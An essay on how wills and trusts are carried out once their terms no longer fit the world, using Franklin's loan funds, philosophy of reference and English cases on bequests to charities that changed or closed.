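# Instructions left by the dead when the things they name no longer exist

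## How an instruction can outlive the things it names

People leave instructions for after their death in wills, trusts and private letters, and they write them in the words of their own time. Others must then act on those words, sometimes for generations, while institutions close, trades die out and familiar categories stop applying. The person who leaves the instructions is the principal, or the testator if the instructions are in a will. Whoever carries them out is the delegate, which may be an executor, a trustee or, more recently, an AI system. Courts have long faced this problem when interpreting old wills and supervising old charities. Philosophers of language ask a related question about how a word keeps referring to the same object. Researchers who study artificial agents say an agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in terms of a model of the world that it has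 since replaced. Benjamin Franklin's gift to Boston and Philadelphia is an unusually well-documented case because it ran for two hundred years and produced many accounts and lawsuits.

### Franklin's loan fund

Ten months before he died, Franklin signed the *Codicil to his Will* (1789), an addition to the will he had made the year before. It left £1,000 each to Boston, his birthplace, and Philadelphia, where two friends had once lent him the money to set up as a printer. He wanted to help other young men in the same way. Each city was to lend the money at 5 per cent a year to "young married artificers", meaning skilled manual workers, who were under 25 and had faithfully served an apprenticeship in the town. A borrower needed two respectable citizens to vouch for his character and guarantee the debt. He could borrow between £15 and £60, and each year he had to pay the interest and a tenth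 of the principal. The managers would then lend these payments to someone else.

Franklin also calculated that £1,000 at 5 per cent compound interest would grow to about £131,000 in each city after a hundred years. He told the managers to spend £100,000 of it on public works and leave £31,000 to grow for another hundred years, when he expected it to reach £4,061,000, of which the city would get £1,061,000 and the state £3 million. He did not tell them how to use this money, "not presuming to carry my views farther."

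Lending began well. According to Appalachian State University's *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia*, the Boston managers heard in a single month from 22 young artificers in fourteen trades, including bricklayers, tanners and hairdressers. For the first few years nearly all the money was out on loan. Qualified applicants then became scarcer, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960). Borrowers held less than 6 per cent of the fund by 1836 and less than 1 per cent by 1866, and the managers made no such loans after 1886. In a letter of December 1836, reprinted in Appalachian State University's *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*, the fund's treasurer, William Minot, counted 255 loans since 1791, but only 91 since July 1811 and lately about one a year.

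Franklin meant his loan to help a journeyman become a master, the last step on a path that began with apprenticeship. By the 1830s many young men were taking factory jobs instead and had no plan to set up on their own. The managers widened eligibility to include an applicant who was "simply a mechanic" or who intended to learn a mechanical trade, but demand for the loans had almost disappeared by the middle of the century. Vierling (1923), in *The Franklin Trust*, found "practically no borrowers" of the type Franklin had in mind, because the apprentice system had almost gone.

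The disappearance of apprentices explains only part of the decline. The judges in 1960 also blamed wider economic change and the difficulty of finding sureties, and Minot's letter supports them. Sureties had repaid at least 50 of the 91 later loans in whole or in part, so respectable citizens had good reason to refuse the role. Minot also thought that a small loan, repayable in instalments, no longer helped a young mechanic much. The managers earned slightly more by placing the money with an insurance company, which paid about 5⅓ per cent, than by lending it at 5 per cent. The surviving figures do not separate these causes. In 1836 Boston probably still had men who met Franklin's conditions on age, marriage and training but either did not want the money or could not find sureties.

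Philadelphia's early trouble was mostly neglect. A committee of the city's Common Council reported in April 1837 that 193 people had borrowed from the fund. Of the 112 who still owed it money, nineteen had repaid nothing, some after 34 years, and 58 bonds were so old that the city might no longer be able to enforce them. On paper the fund was worth $23,627, close to Boston's total of about $24,300, but the committee thought full recovery hopeless. It calculated that steady compounding would have produced nearly $40,000. Boston's fund was also well short of that, and Minot admitted that nobody had taken much care over its growth until about twenty years earlier. None of this had to do with the end of apprenticeship, since uncollected debts would have lost money with any class of borrower.

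When the first century ended, Boston had a little over $391,000 and Philadelphia had roughly $100,000, by HistoryNet's estimate. Franklin's heirs sued for the money in both cities and lost. Philadelphia gave most of its public-works portion to the Franklin Institute, a centre for scientific and technical education. The Boston managers chose a trade school, which they saw as the natural successor to apprenticeship, and paid $329,300 to the city treasurer in January 1894. A dispute over who the lawful managers were then delayed the project for years. The school opened in 1908 as the Franklin Union, with an endowment from the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie that matched Franklin's money.

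The rest stayed in trust for a second century. Boston mostly invested it. *Divvying Up Ben* (DeLeon 1993) reported that Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, though mainly for home mortgages in the last fifty years. Boston eventually found new borrowers too, and Nealon (1993) mentions recent loans to medical students. Home buyers and medical students are very different from a young cooper setting up shop. If Franklin would have rejected this reading of his purpose, it is an instance of drift, in which delegates come to read a goal in a way the principal would not have accepted.

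At the end Boston had about $4.6 million and Philadelphia about $2.3 million. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, compares the combined total of roughly $6.5 million with the $36 million that Franklin had forecast, and faults the managers in both cities for not keeping the money on loan. Boston did better as an investor, but Yenawine told DeLeon that Philadelphia's habit of lending to individuals was "more in keeping with what Franklin wanted", so the larger balance is a poor measure of which city followed his instructions more closely.

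Franklin set no conditions on the final payout, but several of the people who received it still looked to his words for guidance. Philadelphia's mayor first proposed a celebration featuring the singer Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, he appointed a panel, which recommended that the city spend its share, about $520,000 according to *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield 1990), on training high-school graduates in a craft or trade. Pennsylvania split its own share between the Franklin Institute and community foundations around the state. In the Los Angeles Times article *Ben Franklin's Bequest Helps Students Pay for College*, the president of one foundation said the phrase "young artificers" had been "sort of a clue", and her foundation chose technical scholarships. In Massachusetts, the school that succeeded the Franklin Union claimed the whole fund. Greaney ruled for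 the city and the state in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), but according to a later note on Nealon's article, the legislature then passed a law giving the money to the school.

### Empty terms and split terms

A word's referent is the thing or class of things it picks out. An empty term is a word that no longer has a referent. A split term is a word whose single original referent has been replaced by two or more candidates.

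Franklin set several conditions for his borrowers. Boston always had married men under 25, but eventually hardly any of them met another condition, a completed apprenticeship. The decline was gradual, so the managers never reached a day when they obviously had to stop and ask a court what to do.

His instructions about who should run the Boston fund failed more clearly. He had named the town's selectmen, its elected executive board, together with the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches. When Boston became a city in 1822, its board of selectmen ceased to exist, so his instructions named officials the city no longer had. The aldermen took the selectmen's places in managing the fund, and hardly anyone minded for some eighty years. Once there was a large sum to spend, the question went to court, and Knowlton (1903) held in *City of Boston v. Doyle* that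 the aldermen had never had any authority over the fund.

Around 1815 the Congregational churches divided into a Unitarian branch and an Orthodox one. Both kept the old form of church government. The oldest church of Franklin's day was on the Unitarian side, so it kept its seat among the managers only if "Congregational" described a church's government rather than its doctrine. Knowlton decided that it did. He did not believe that Franklin had been thinking about "nice shades of distinction" over the Trinity, and took him to mean the sort of church that people in Massachusetts called Congregational, chiefly because of how it governed itself.

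The other two churches were easier to deal with. King's Chapel had ceased to be Episcopalian, so "oldest Episcopalian church" now applied to Christ Church and still identified exactly one building and one minister. The Presbyterians had no church in Boston when the fund began, according to the bill of complaint in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Higginson v. Turner* (1898), so that term referred to nothing at first and gained a referent only later.

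Knowlton's ruling on "Congregational" is an example of construction, a court's reading of what the words of a legal document mean. Construction could settle that question because there were two candidates to choose between, but it could not supply selectmen when none existed. To replace them, Knowlton relied on the rule that when a public charity cannot follow its founder's directions exactly, a court should carry out the general purpose "as nearly as practicable". He asked why Franklin might have picked such men, decided that Franklin wanted capable and representative citizens, and called for nine new managers, the same number as before, including the mayor. A similar idea underlies cy pres, the doctrine that redirects a failed charitable gift to a purpose near the one the donor chose.

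### Instructions that fail for other reasons

An instruction can be clear and still be impossible to carry out. Franklin wanted £100,000 of an expected £131,000 spent on Boston's public works after the first century. By Vierling's conversion, £100,000 was about $487,000, but the entire fund came to only $391,000. The managers kept to Franklin's proportions and handed over 100/131 of what they had.

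Sometimes the goal has already been achieved by the time the delegate acts. Franklin recommended that, after a hundred years, Philadelphia use part of the money he left it to pipe in water from Wissahickon Creek, "if not done before". If the city had laid the pipes by then, the creek and town he named would still have existed, but the managers would have had nothing left to do about the water.

A vague term is vague from the day it is written. Franklin required borrowers to have a "good moral character", and there must have been doubtful cases among the first applicants in 1791, just as there would be now. But "Congregational" worked well enough when Franklin used it, and became a problem only after the churches divided.

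The principal may also stop wanting the thing. In his will of July 1788, Franklin left £2,000 to make the Schuylkill River navigable. Less than a year later, he had learned that the work was unlikely to start for many years and had thought of a use for the money that he hoped would do more good. The river had not changed and the will still described it correctly, but he revoked the gift and put the £2,000 into the two loan funds.

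These categories can overlap. The managers' successors told the court in the 1950s that the loans had become impossible, and the main reason was that the borrowers no longer existed. Which description comes first still affects what a delegate should do next. If money runs short, the delegate can do as much of the same thing as the money allows, but if the borrowers have disappeared, someone has to decide who, if anyone, should replace them.

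### What death changes

Franklin could cancel the Schuylkill gift because he was still alive. Someone carrying out a living person's instructions can report that the apprentices are running out and ask for new orders. After that person dies, only their words, their history and perhaps some witnesses remain. By the last loan in 1886, anyone who had discussed the plan with Franklin was long dead.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) traces ordinary agency to a legal definition built on the principal's right of control. Such an agency normally ends when the principal dies, unlike a will or a trust. An AI system could technically keep acting after its principal's death, regardless of the law.

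Franklin owed his start to a loan from friends, which suggests that he cared about getting a young man into business and might have accepted another route into a trade. But he had run away from his own apprenticeship at seventeen and come to regret it, and Vierling inferred from the codicil that Franklin wanted no one who had broken their indentures to borrow from the fund. On that view, the apprenticeship was part of what he meant to reward, and a factory mechanic who had never served one is a weaker substitute for the borrowers he named.

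His words left room for disagreement too. In 1959 the Franklin Foundation, the corporation that by then managed the Boston fund, asked the court to end the trust early and give the money to the technical school. It argued that the loans were Franklin's whole purpose and that nobody could make them any more. The judges refused because they found a second purpose, to build up large gifts for the city and the state. Franklin had not said what should happen if the lending stopped but the fund could keep growing. Both sides drew on the same sentence of the codicil. The foundation stressed his hope that no money would "lie dead or be diverted to other purposes", and the judges pointed to the next words, his hope that it would be "continually augmenting by the Interest".

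## What happens to a word when its object disappears or divides

Franklin's codicil gave a place among the managers of the Boston fund to the minister of the oldest Episcopalian church, a description that picked out Christ Church. If he had named King's Chapel instead, its minister would have kept a place whatever the congregation came to believe. A proper name usually continues to refer to the same thing after a change like that, while a description applies to whatever now fits it. Many words in a will are general terms such as "mechanic", "church" or "water", and philosophers disagree about what connects these terms to the things they apply to. The disagreement matters most when the things change, or when people discover that they were wrong about them.

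### Descriptions and causal chains

On a description theory, speakers associate a word with a set of descriptions, and the word refers to whatever fits them. If nothing fits them any more, the word refers to nothing. The theory suits much of what testators write, because they often spell out the description, as Franklin did when he specified his borrowers' age, marital status and apprenticeship.

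The theory has trouble with people who hold false beliefs about the thing they are discussing. Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, give the example of the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who helped to discover oxygen but thought it was the source of all acids. Nothing is the source of all acids, so if that description helped to fix what he meant by "oxygen", he was talking about nothing. This is hard to believe, since he had the gas in his laboratory. The problem is worse if every term in a theory depends on its links with all the others. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), Michael Devitt points out that, on this view, when scientists replace an inaccurate theory, all of its terms turn out to have referred to nothing. By the same reasoning, one serious mistake in a dead woman's letter could mean that every noun in it refers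 to nothing.

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam offered a different account, the causal theory. Someone introduces a word for a thing or a sample, and later speakers inherit the reference from earlier ones, even if they know little about the thing or are wrong about it. Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973) supports this with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid people there call "water" has a complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and an Earth speaker and his Twin Earth double could have had exactly the same thoughts about what they drank. Putnam held that the Earth speaker's word nevertheless covered only H2O, in 1750 as much as in 1950. When someone points at a glass and says "this liquid is water", the word covers whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the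 glass, and chemists may take a long time to find out what that is. If the glass turns out to hold gin, the definition doesn't apply, because the speaker never intended that sample to count.

Ordinary speakers can also rely on experts to fix what a word refers to. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour, which lets a testator leave money for planting elms without knowing what an elm looks like.

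On the causal theory, then, new knowledge corrects our beliefs about a thing without changing what its name refers to. A 1750 instruction to give the horses water never permitted XYZ, although neither the principal nor the delegate could have known this. A name also does not come to refer to a substitute when the thing it names disappears. If disease killed every elm, the instruction to plant elms would still be about elms, and the delegate would have none to plant.

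The theory is weaker when a word might have attached to several things. A tiger is also a mammal and an animal, so pointing at one does not settle which kind the new word names. Philosophers call this the qua problem, because the speaker has to pick out the animal *qua* tiger. One answer is that natural kinds form a single hierarchy and speakers intend a particular level of it, but Iikawa and Sasaki reply that scientists use kinds that cut across any such hierarchy, and conclude that a word's reference depends partly on some description. The qua problem is worse for human institutions. Any Congregational church that Franklin might have pointed to in 1789 had both a form of government and a doctrine, so pointing to it could not have shown whether the word meant churches with that government or churches with that doctrine.

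### Lewis on filling a role

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), the philosopher David Lewis treats a theory's new terms as names for whatever fills a role. He starts with a theory that introduces new terms using words people already understand. He writes the whole theory as one long sentence and replaces each new term with a variable. Any group of things that makes the resulting formula true is a realization of the theory. If exactly one group does, the new terms name its members. For a theory T with a single new term t, the definition is t = the x such that T[x].

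Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explained this with a detective story. A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. He says who met whom in a bar in Reading, who set a bomb in the attic and who handed over the lead pipe. The guests have never heard these names and know only what the story says about them. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, they have to conclude that those three are X, Y and Z.

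If the story is not even nearly true of anybody, the names refer to nothing. Lewis's scientific example is phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Such a name still has a meaning, because we know what it would have referred to if the theory had been right. He compared it with "the moon of Venus", which has a meaning even though Venus has no moon.

The detective may also have made a small mistake, such as saying 11:17 when Y went to the attic at 11:37. Strictly, the story is then true of no one, but Lewis let the names refer to the people who come nearest to fitting it, provided that one group is nearest and is near enough. He did not say how to measure nearness, which he thought "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". Some cases have no clear answer. Chemists who believed in phlogiston called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", and in *Reduction of Mind*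 Lewis supposed it was indeterminate whether that phrase referred to oxygen or to nothing.

Lewis changed his mind about roles that are filled twice. In 1970 and 1972 he thought that if the detective's story were equally true of a second group, Green, White and Scarlet, the names in it would refer to nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" refers to nothing because Mars has two. On Rudolf Carnap's account, the names would refer to one of the groups, but nothing would show which. Lewis resisted this because he saw no way to choose that was not arbitrary. He also thought that scientists could reasonably hope for theories with only one realization. Later, in *Reduction of Mind*, he leaned towards saying that such a name is ambiguous in reference.

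The two verdicts have different consequences for a delegate. If a name that fits two things refers to nothing, a gift to "the Congregational church" fails once there are two candidates. If the name is ambiguous, the gift survives and somebody has to choose between them. Knowlton's 1903 ruling on Franklin's ministers fits Lewis's later view, since Knowlton took the word to have candidates and chose between them.

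The selectmen are closer to the case of the small mistake, because Boston's aldermen came fairly near to filling their role, and for eighty years the city treated them as near enough. Lewis could take the roles from the detective's story, but Franklin named an office without explaining why he chose it. The aldermen were a good fit if the role was to be the town's elected executive, but on Knowlton's broader view, many other people could have filled it. A delegate has to decide how much belongs in the role before asking which candidate comes nearest to filling it, and Lewis's method assumes this has already been decided.

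### Newton's two masses

Hartry Field, whose lead Lewis was following, asked in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) what Isaac Newton's word "mass" referred to, given that relativity distinguishes two quantities the word could name. Rest mass, also called proper mass, is the same however fast a body moves. Relativistic mass grows with speed and equals the rest mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 0.6 of the speed of light, the square root is √(1 − 0.36), or 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms.

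At ordinary speeds the difference between rest mass and relativistic mass is too small to notice. For a body moving at 30 metres a second it is about five parts in a thousand million million. Newton had no occasion to choose between the two quantities, and neither fits everything he believed about mass. He held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that a body's mass is the same whether or not it moves, which is true only of rest mass. Field argued that there is no fact about which of the two Newton was referring to. It would be just as odd to say that he referred to nothing, since so much of what he said about mass was right. Field concluded that "mass" partially denoted both.

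This gives a test for old sentences. Put each candidate in turn in place of "mass" and see what happens.

| Sentence | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Of two bodies moving at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | True | False |
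| The mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts | False | True |
| At every speed, force is mass times acceleration | False | False |

The two readings give different results for a 1-kilogram body moving at 0.6 of the speed of light. If the speed of light counts as 1, the body's momentum is 0.75, which is its relativistic mass times its velocity. Using rest mass instead gives only 0.6. For the sentence about parts and wholes, imagine two such bodies flying towards each other at that speed. Their relativistic masses add up to 2.5 kilograms. Because their momenta cancel, the pair as a whole is at rest, and its rest mass is also 2.5 kilograms, although the rest masses of the two bodies add up to only 2. The sentence about force fails on both readings, because speeding the body up along its line of travel takes a force of about 1.95 times its rest mass times the acceleration, while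 rest mass would give a factor of 1 and relativistic mass a factor of 1.25.

Other writers think that Newton's word "mass" had a single referent. *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) takes it to be rest mass, which means Newton was wrong to think masses add up. Like most physicists today, it rejects relativistic mass altogether. According to *On the concept of relativistic mass* (2007), the pressure to reserve "mass" for rest mass grew with particle physics, because particle physicists want to study the intrinsic properties of particles. That is a good reason to use the word this way now, but weak evidence of what Newton was referring to.

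The historian of science Thomas Kuhn took a more radical view, which *Meaning spaces* describes as the instability of reference. He held that the equations physicists derive from relativity at low speeds look like Newton's laws but are about something else. *The Newtonian Limit* argues instead that "mass" kept its referent when the theory changed. Field's proposal lies between these positions and explains why people could keep using so much of Newton's mechanics without first settling the question.

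Iikawa and Sasaki object that if partial reference is the right account of "mass", it should also apply to "water" in the sixteenth century, when nobody could tell H2O from XYZ. Someone who pointed at a glass of XYZ and said "this is water" would then have said something neither true nor false, but most people feel that it was false. The objection has some force for water, because later chemists could find out what the stuff in the lakes had been all along. It has much less for a word like "Congregational", because no experiment could show which kind of church Franklin had meant.

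### Acting on a split term

The same test works on instructions. Suppose someone who knew only Newton's physics left an order to stop every parcel with a mass of more than 1 kilogram, and the parcels now travel at 0.6 of the speed of light. A parcel with a rest mass of 0.8 kilograms or less may pass whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass, because its relativistic mass is at most 1 kilogram. A parcel with a rest mass above 1 kilogram must stop in both cases. If the rest mass is above 0.8 kilograms but no more than 1 kilogram, the parcel must stop only if "mass" means relativistic mass, and the writer never chose between the two meanings.

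A will can produce the same pattern. Suppose a testator leaves £100 to "the oldest Congregational church" in a town, and the churches then divide as they did in Boston. If "Congregational" refers to church government, the oldest church is Unitarian, but if it refers to doctrine, the money belongs to an Orthodox church founded later. The executor can keep the money safe and reject a claim from a Baptist church without choosing between these readings. Paying either the Unitarian or the Orthodox church complies with the will on one reading and breaks it on the other. Paying each of them £50 breaks the will on both readings, even though it looks fair, because each reading gives one church the whole sum.

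So a careful delegate can do only what complies with the instruction on every reading. This works well for an order to keep a collection of books dry, which the delegate can follow while people argue about who should own the books. It helps little with an order to pay one church by Christmas, since even waiting past Christmas breaks the order on both readings. The delegate also needs a list of possible readings, and this test doesn't weight them. The researcher Peter de Blanc's method for artificial agents does use weights, matching each state in a new model to old states by probability.

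### Open texture

Field could list his candidates because relativity had already supplied them, but a testator has to write before anyone knows what the candidates will be. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this condition "open texture". However tightly we define an expression, there are still possible cases, perhaps remote ones, where there would be no right answer to whether it applies. Waismann had called this the porosity of concepts in German, and his colleague William Kneale suggested the English term, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023).

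In *Rethinking Hart*, Zeifert lists Waismann's deliberately strange examples, including a gigantic cat, a friend who disappears and a piece of radioactive gold. Learning the word "cat" from ordinary cats does not teach us what to say if one grew to an enormous size or came back to life after dying. We might call it a cat with extraordinary properties or decide that it belonged to a new species, and our earlier use of the word would not make either answer wrong. Waismann's explanation was that we cannot foresee every circumstance that might affect how we use a word.

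Open texture differs from vagueness. *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* treats open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and notes that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. Franklin's "good moral character" was vague, and he could have improved it by listing the offences that would disqualify a borrower. He could also have defined "Congregational" by church government if the coming division had occurred to him. But he could not have listed every way churches might divide, and each word he added would have had its own open texture.

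*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. With the giant cat, we may not know whether the word applies, or there may be nothing to know. A delegate needs to know which it is. If the answer exists but is hidden, the sensible course is to consult a zoologist, who on Putnam's theory may well settle the matter. If there is no answer, the delegate should stop looking and ask who has the authority to choose.

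### The Druids and the aeroplane

Waismann's cases show that a word's existing use can fail to settle whether the word applies. A story that the philosopher Mark Wilson told in 1982 is about what people do then. As Iikawa and Sasaki retell it, a group of druids drifted to a desert island in ancient times and speak a language much like old English. When an aeroplane, which they have never seen before, flies over, they call it a "bird". But if they had first found the same aeroplane crashed in the forest, they would have called it a "house".

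Wilson concluded that before the aeroplane came, it was indeterminate whether "bird" applied to it. He compared words with thermometers, which work properly only under certain conditions. The druids had used "bird" for feathered animals and for things like the ones they had already met, and it worked well within that range. Outside that range, the word's use can be extended in more than one way, and which way it goes depends on an accident of timing.

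Suppose an old druid told his children never to break up a bird, and died a year before an aeroplane came. If the children first see it in the air, they will think they have to leave it alone. If they first find it crashed, they will think they may strip it for metal. The druid's words and thoughts are the same in both cases, and so is the machine. The children are not careless or dishonest in either case. They apply the word in the way that seems natural to them, and would probably be surprised to hear that there was another way.

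Some slow changes in old trusts may have happened this way. In Boston, mechanics gradually replaced apprentices. If the mechanics had all arrived at once, while there were still plenty of apprentices, the managers might have seen them as a different kind of person.

### Whether later speakers settle earlier meanings

Wilson thought that the druids' word was indeterminate until they met the aeroplane. The philosopher Henry Jackman goes further and thinks that later use can help settle what a word meant earlier. In *Construction and continuity*, Jackman (2020) calls this view temporal externalism. It holds that what we mean by a word now depends on its past, present and future use. In a 1999 article quoted in *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, he imagined an islander called Edwin whose word for birds is "ave". If the aeroplane lands in front of Edwin, he will conclude that he "always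 meant flying thing" and was wrong to think all aves were alive. If he finds it crashed, he will conclude that he always meant bird and was wrong to think only aves could fly. Jackman accepts Edwin's view of what he meant in both cases.

Gold is a more realistic example. In the eighteenth century people identified gold as the metal that only aqua regia, a mixture of acids, would dissolve. Then they came across platinum, which also dissolves only in aqua regia. They classified the two as different metals, but they could have called both "gold". Defenders of temporal externalism say that if they had, everyone who had ever used the word "gold" would have been referring to both metals.

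This describes fairly well how people talk about their own past. Few of us think our words change meaning every time we settle a new case. But if later use helps to fix earlier meaning, survivors can settle what a dead person meant, which is awkward because some of them may inherit the money. Jackman mentions a version of this worry from the philosopher Herman Cappelen, who thinks temporal externalism leaves us with even less control over what we mean, because refinements may come after we have died. Jackman answers that speakers still have some control and can contribute to what a word has always meant. He adds that future use counts only where past and present use leave open what a word covers.

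The limit rules out the worst abuses. Franklin and his neighbours knew exactly who the selectmen were, so later usage could not make "selectmen" in the codicil mean aldermen. The meaning of "Congregational" was not fully settled, so the survivors' usage could count. Courts face a related choice when they decide whether to give a word in a will its meaning at signing or a later one.

Another objection is that temporal externalists leave later speakers no way to be wrong. Iikawa and Sasaki take it from the philosopher Jaakko Reinikainen, who asks how really fixing an old word's meaning differs from merely thinking one has fixed it. In Iikawa and Sasaki's own version of temporal externalism, later speakers can fail in two ways. Their description of the thing may be false or fit more than one kind, or they may be mistaken about what earlier speakers associated with the word. An executor could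 easily make the second mistake, and it would still be a mistake even if the whole family agreed with him.

Their theory covers only natural kinds, however, where the reason for deferring to later speakers is much stronger. Modern chemists know more about water than anyone did in the sixteenth century. But knowing how the Congregational churches had divided gave Bostonians in 1903 more candidates to choose from, without a better understanding of what Franklin had been talking about in 1789.

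Jussi Haukioja, who also defends temporal externalism, ties it more closely to the original speaker. In his version, the view is true of a speaker's word if she is disposed to re-evaluate how she uses it when she learns how her community will use it later. She must have this disposition when she speaks, but she need never learn about the later use. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* replies that such a disposition must rest on a belief with gaps for events that nobody can foresee, and that no one has explained how a present belief could contain such gaps. This reply seems too demanding, because people often accept or reject a new use of a word without having held any earlier belief about it.

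Haukioja's condition is useful for thinking about the dead because it makes their own attitudes count. It distinguishes a principal who would have accepted the new use without concern from one who would have been appalled, which is close to the distinction between an acceptable new reading and drift. The condition is much harder to apply after a death, since nobody can now tell Franklin about factory mechanics and watch his reaction.

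## Bequests to institutions and of property that no longer exists

When Marjorie Thompson of Sunderland died in April 2020, she left most of her estate to fifteen organisations, most of them concerned with animals. Her solicitor had copied their names and addresses from one will to the next for years, and seven of the fifteen entries left doubt about who should be paid. He could not remember why he had worded them that way. The only earlier will found had the same list, and her bank records showed only two small annual donations. With so little other evidence, Judge Davis-White had to rely mainly on the wording of the will when he decided the case in the High Court, *William John Dryden v Lorna Young & Ors* (2024).

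He first set out the questions English courts ask about such gifts. A court begins by asking what the name referred to when the testator signed the will. It then asks whether the gift was to that body or to its work, what has happened to both since, and who takes the money if the gift fails. Courts sometimes decide by the body's legal identity, sometimes by its work and sometimes by the judge's view of what the testator wanted, and these can lead to different recipients.

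### Finding the body that the will names

A wrong name or address seldom matters if one organisation fits the description well enough. Mrs Thompson left a share to "The Home Rest for Horses" at Sheep Lane, Whitchurch, Shropshire. No charity had that name, but Horseworld Trust used the working name Home of Rest for Horses and had operated from Sleep Lane in Whitchurch, Bristol. The judge had no doubt that it should have the money. This is close to Lewis's rule that a name refers to the nearest candidate if it is near enough. A change of name matters even less. The Society for the Promotion of Nature Reserves had changed its name in 1976, 1981 and 2003, but it remained the same chartered corporation and took its share.

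Courts read a will's description of an institution as of the day the testator signed. Queen's College, Belfast, dissolved in 1909, and a university took over its work on the same site. A woman who signed her will in February 1910 left the college £3,000 for a scholarship. In *Re Magrath* (1913), the court treated "Queen's College" as a mistaken description of the university, so the university received the money.

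In *Re Finger* (1972), a will signed in 1930 left a gift to the National Council for Maternity and Child Welfare, which wound itself up in 1948. An association took over the council's work and nearly all its assets, but it could not claim the gift under the council's name, because in 1930 the name had clearly meant the council. The money stayed with charity only because the court applied cy pres. So a court can interpret a name loosely if it was already out of date when the will was signed, but not if it was accurate then.

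Mrs Thompson's gift to the "Animal Defence Society" resembled the Belfast case. A court had ordered the society to be wound up in 1989, 27 years before she signed her last will, and its surplus assets had gone to the Animal Defence Trust, which carried on its work. Davis-White read the society's name as a misdescription of the trust. But the address in her will was the society's office in 1971, so she may well have first chosen the society while it was still active. On that view, the description was right when she first used it and became a mistake when her solicitor copied it into a later will. The trust would have received the money either way, because the judge would otherwise have sent it there by cy pres.

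A gift can also go to the institution whose name matches the will exactly, even when another seems more likely to have been intended. In a 1915 case, a Scottish will left money to "The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children". Scotland had its own society, with "Scottish" in its name, but the English society received the gift because its name matched exactly.

### The body or its work

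English law treats a gift to an unincorporated charity as a gift for the charity's purposes, because the charity is not a legal person separate from its members or trustees. A company or chartered corporation is a legal person, so a gift to it becomes its own property. The wording of a will can override either default.

In *Re Ovey* (1885), a testator left money to the "Ophthalmic Hospital" near Hanover Square in London. An eye infirmary near the square had closed about nine years before he signed his will and had passed its remaining funds to the hospital at Moorfields. The court decided that he wanted to help one particular hospital, so Moorfields got nothing. *Re Finger* also involved a gift to the Radium Commission, which organised supplies of radium until the National Health Service made it unnecessary. The judge found nothing in the will showing that the commission itself was essential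 to the gift, and kept the money for the same kind of work.

Mrs Thompson's gift to "The Donkey Sanctuary" gave an address in Woodley, Berkshire, where Violet Philpin had run a sanctuary until she died in June 1974. Elisabeth Svendsen, who had founded another sanctuary, learned that she had inherited 204 donkeys. The two charities merged that September, and Svendsen's became The Donkey Sanctuary. Davis-White thought that the words of the will, taken alone, pointed to Philpin's sanctuary. But those words described the sanctuary's work, donkeys had come to it from all over the country, and nobody had shown that Mrs Thompson had any connection with Woodley. He therefore decided that the gift was for the care of donkeys and gave it to the merged charity.

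He relied for this on *Re Faraker* (1912), where the successor's work was less like the original charity's. Hannah Bayly had founded a charity in 1756 for poor widows in Rotherhithe. In 1905 the Charity Commissioners combined it with thirteen others in a fund for the local poor, and their scheme did not mention widows. A testator who died in 1911 had left £200 to "Mrs Bailey's charity". The Court of Appeal gave the money to the combined fund, reasoning that anyone who simply names a charity accepts its lawful purposes as they change. That is a fair assumption about many donors, but one who had chosen this charity because it helped widows might have objected that the fund had drifted from that purpose.

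The will's wording was a greater obstacle in the High Court case *British Camelids Limited v Brooke Hospital for Animals & Ors* (2025). Candia Midworth signed a will in 1994 that ultimately left the residue, the part of an estate that remains after debts and other gifts, to "such of the following that exist at the date of my death", followed by six names. When she died in 2022, three of the charities had transferred everything to new companies and a wildlife sanctuary had closed. British Camelids argued that only it and one other organisation still existed, and that each should receive half. The judge, Master McQuail, disagreed because a gift to an unincorporated charity is a gift for its purposes, so "exist" had to mean that the purposes still existed. The three new companies took their shares, and the closed sanctuary's share was to go to some of the other parties by cy pres.

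Counsel for British Camelids had objected that this made the condition meaningless, and she had a point, since the rescue of wild animals is unlikely ever to stop being a charitable purpose. The ruling is easier to accept for the Brooke Hospital, which went on treating working horses and donkeys after it became a company, a change Mrs Midworth had no obvious reason to care about. But the wildlife sanctuary had shut, and most people would say that it no longer existed.

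Under the rule for corporations, a gift can end up funding none of the work it was meant to support. The Animal Health Trust, a chartered corporation, went into liquidation in 2020 but still existed in law when Mrs Thompson died. Davis-White therefore directed that her gift, about £105,000 before costs, should go to the liquidators, who were already dealing with creditors' claims. She is unlikely to have wanted this.

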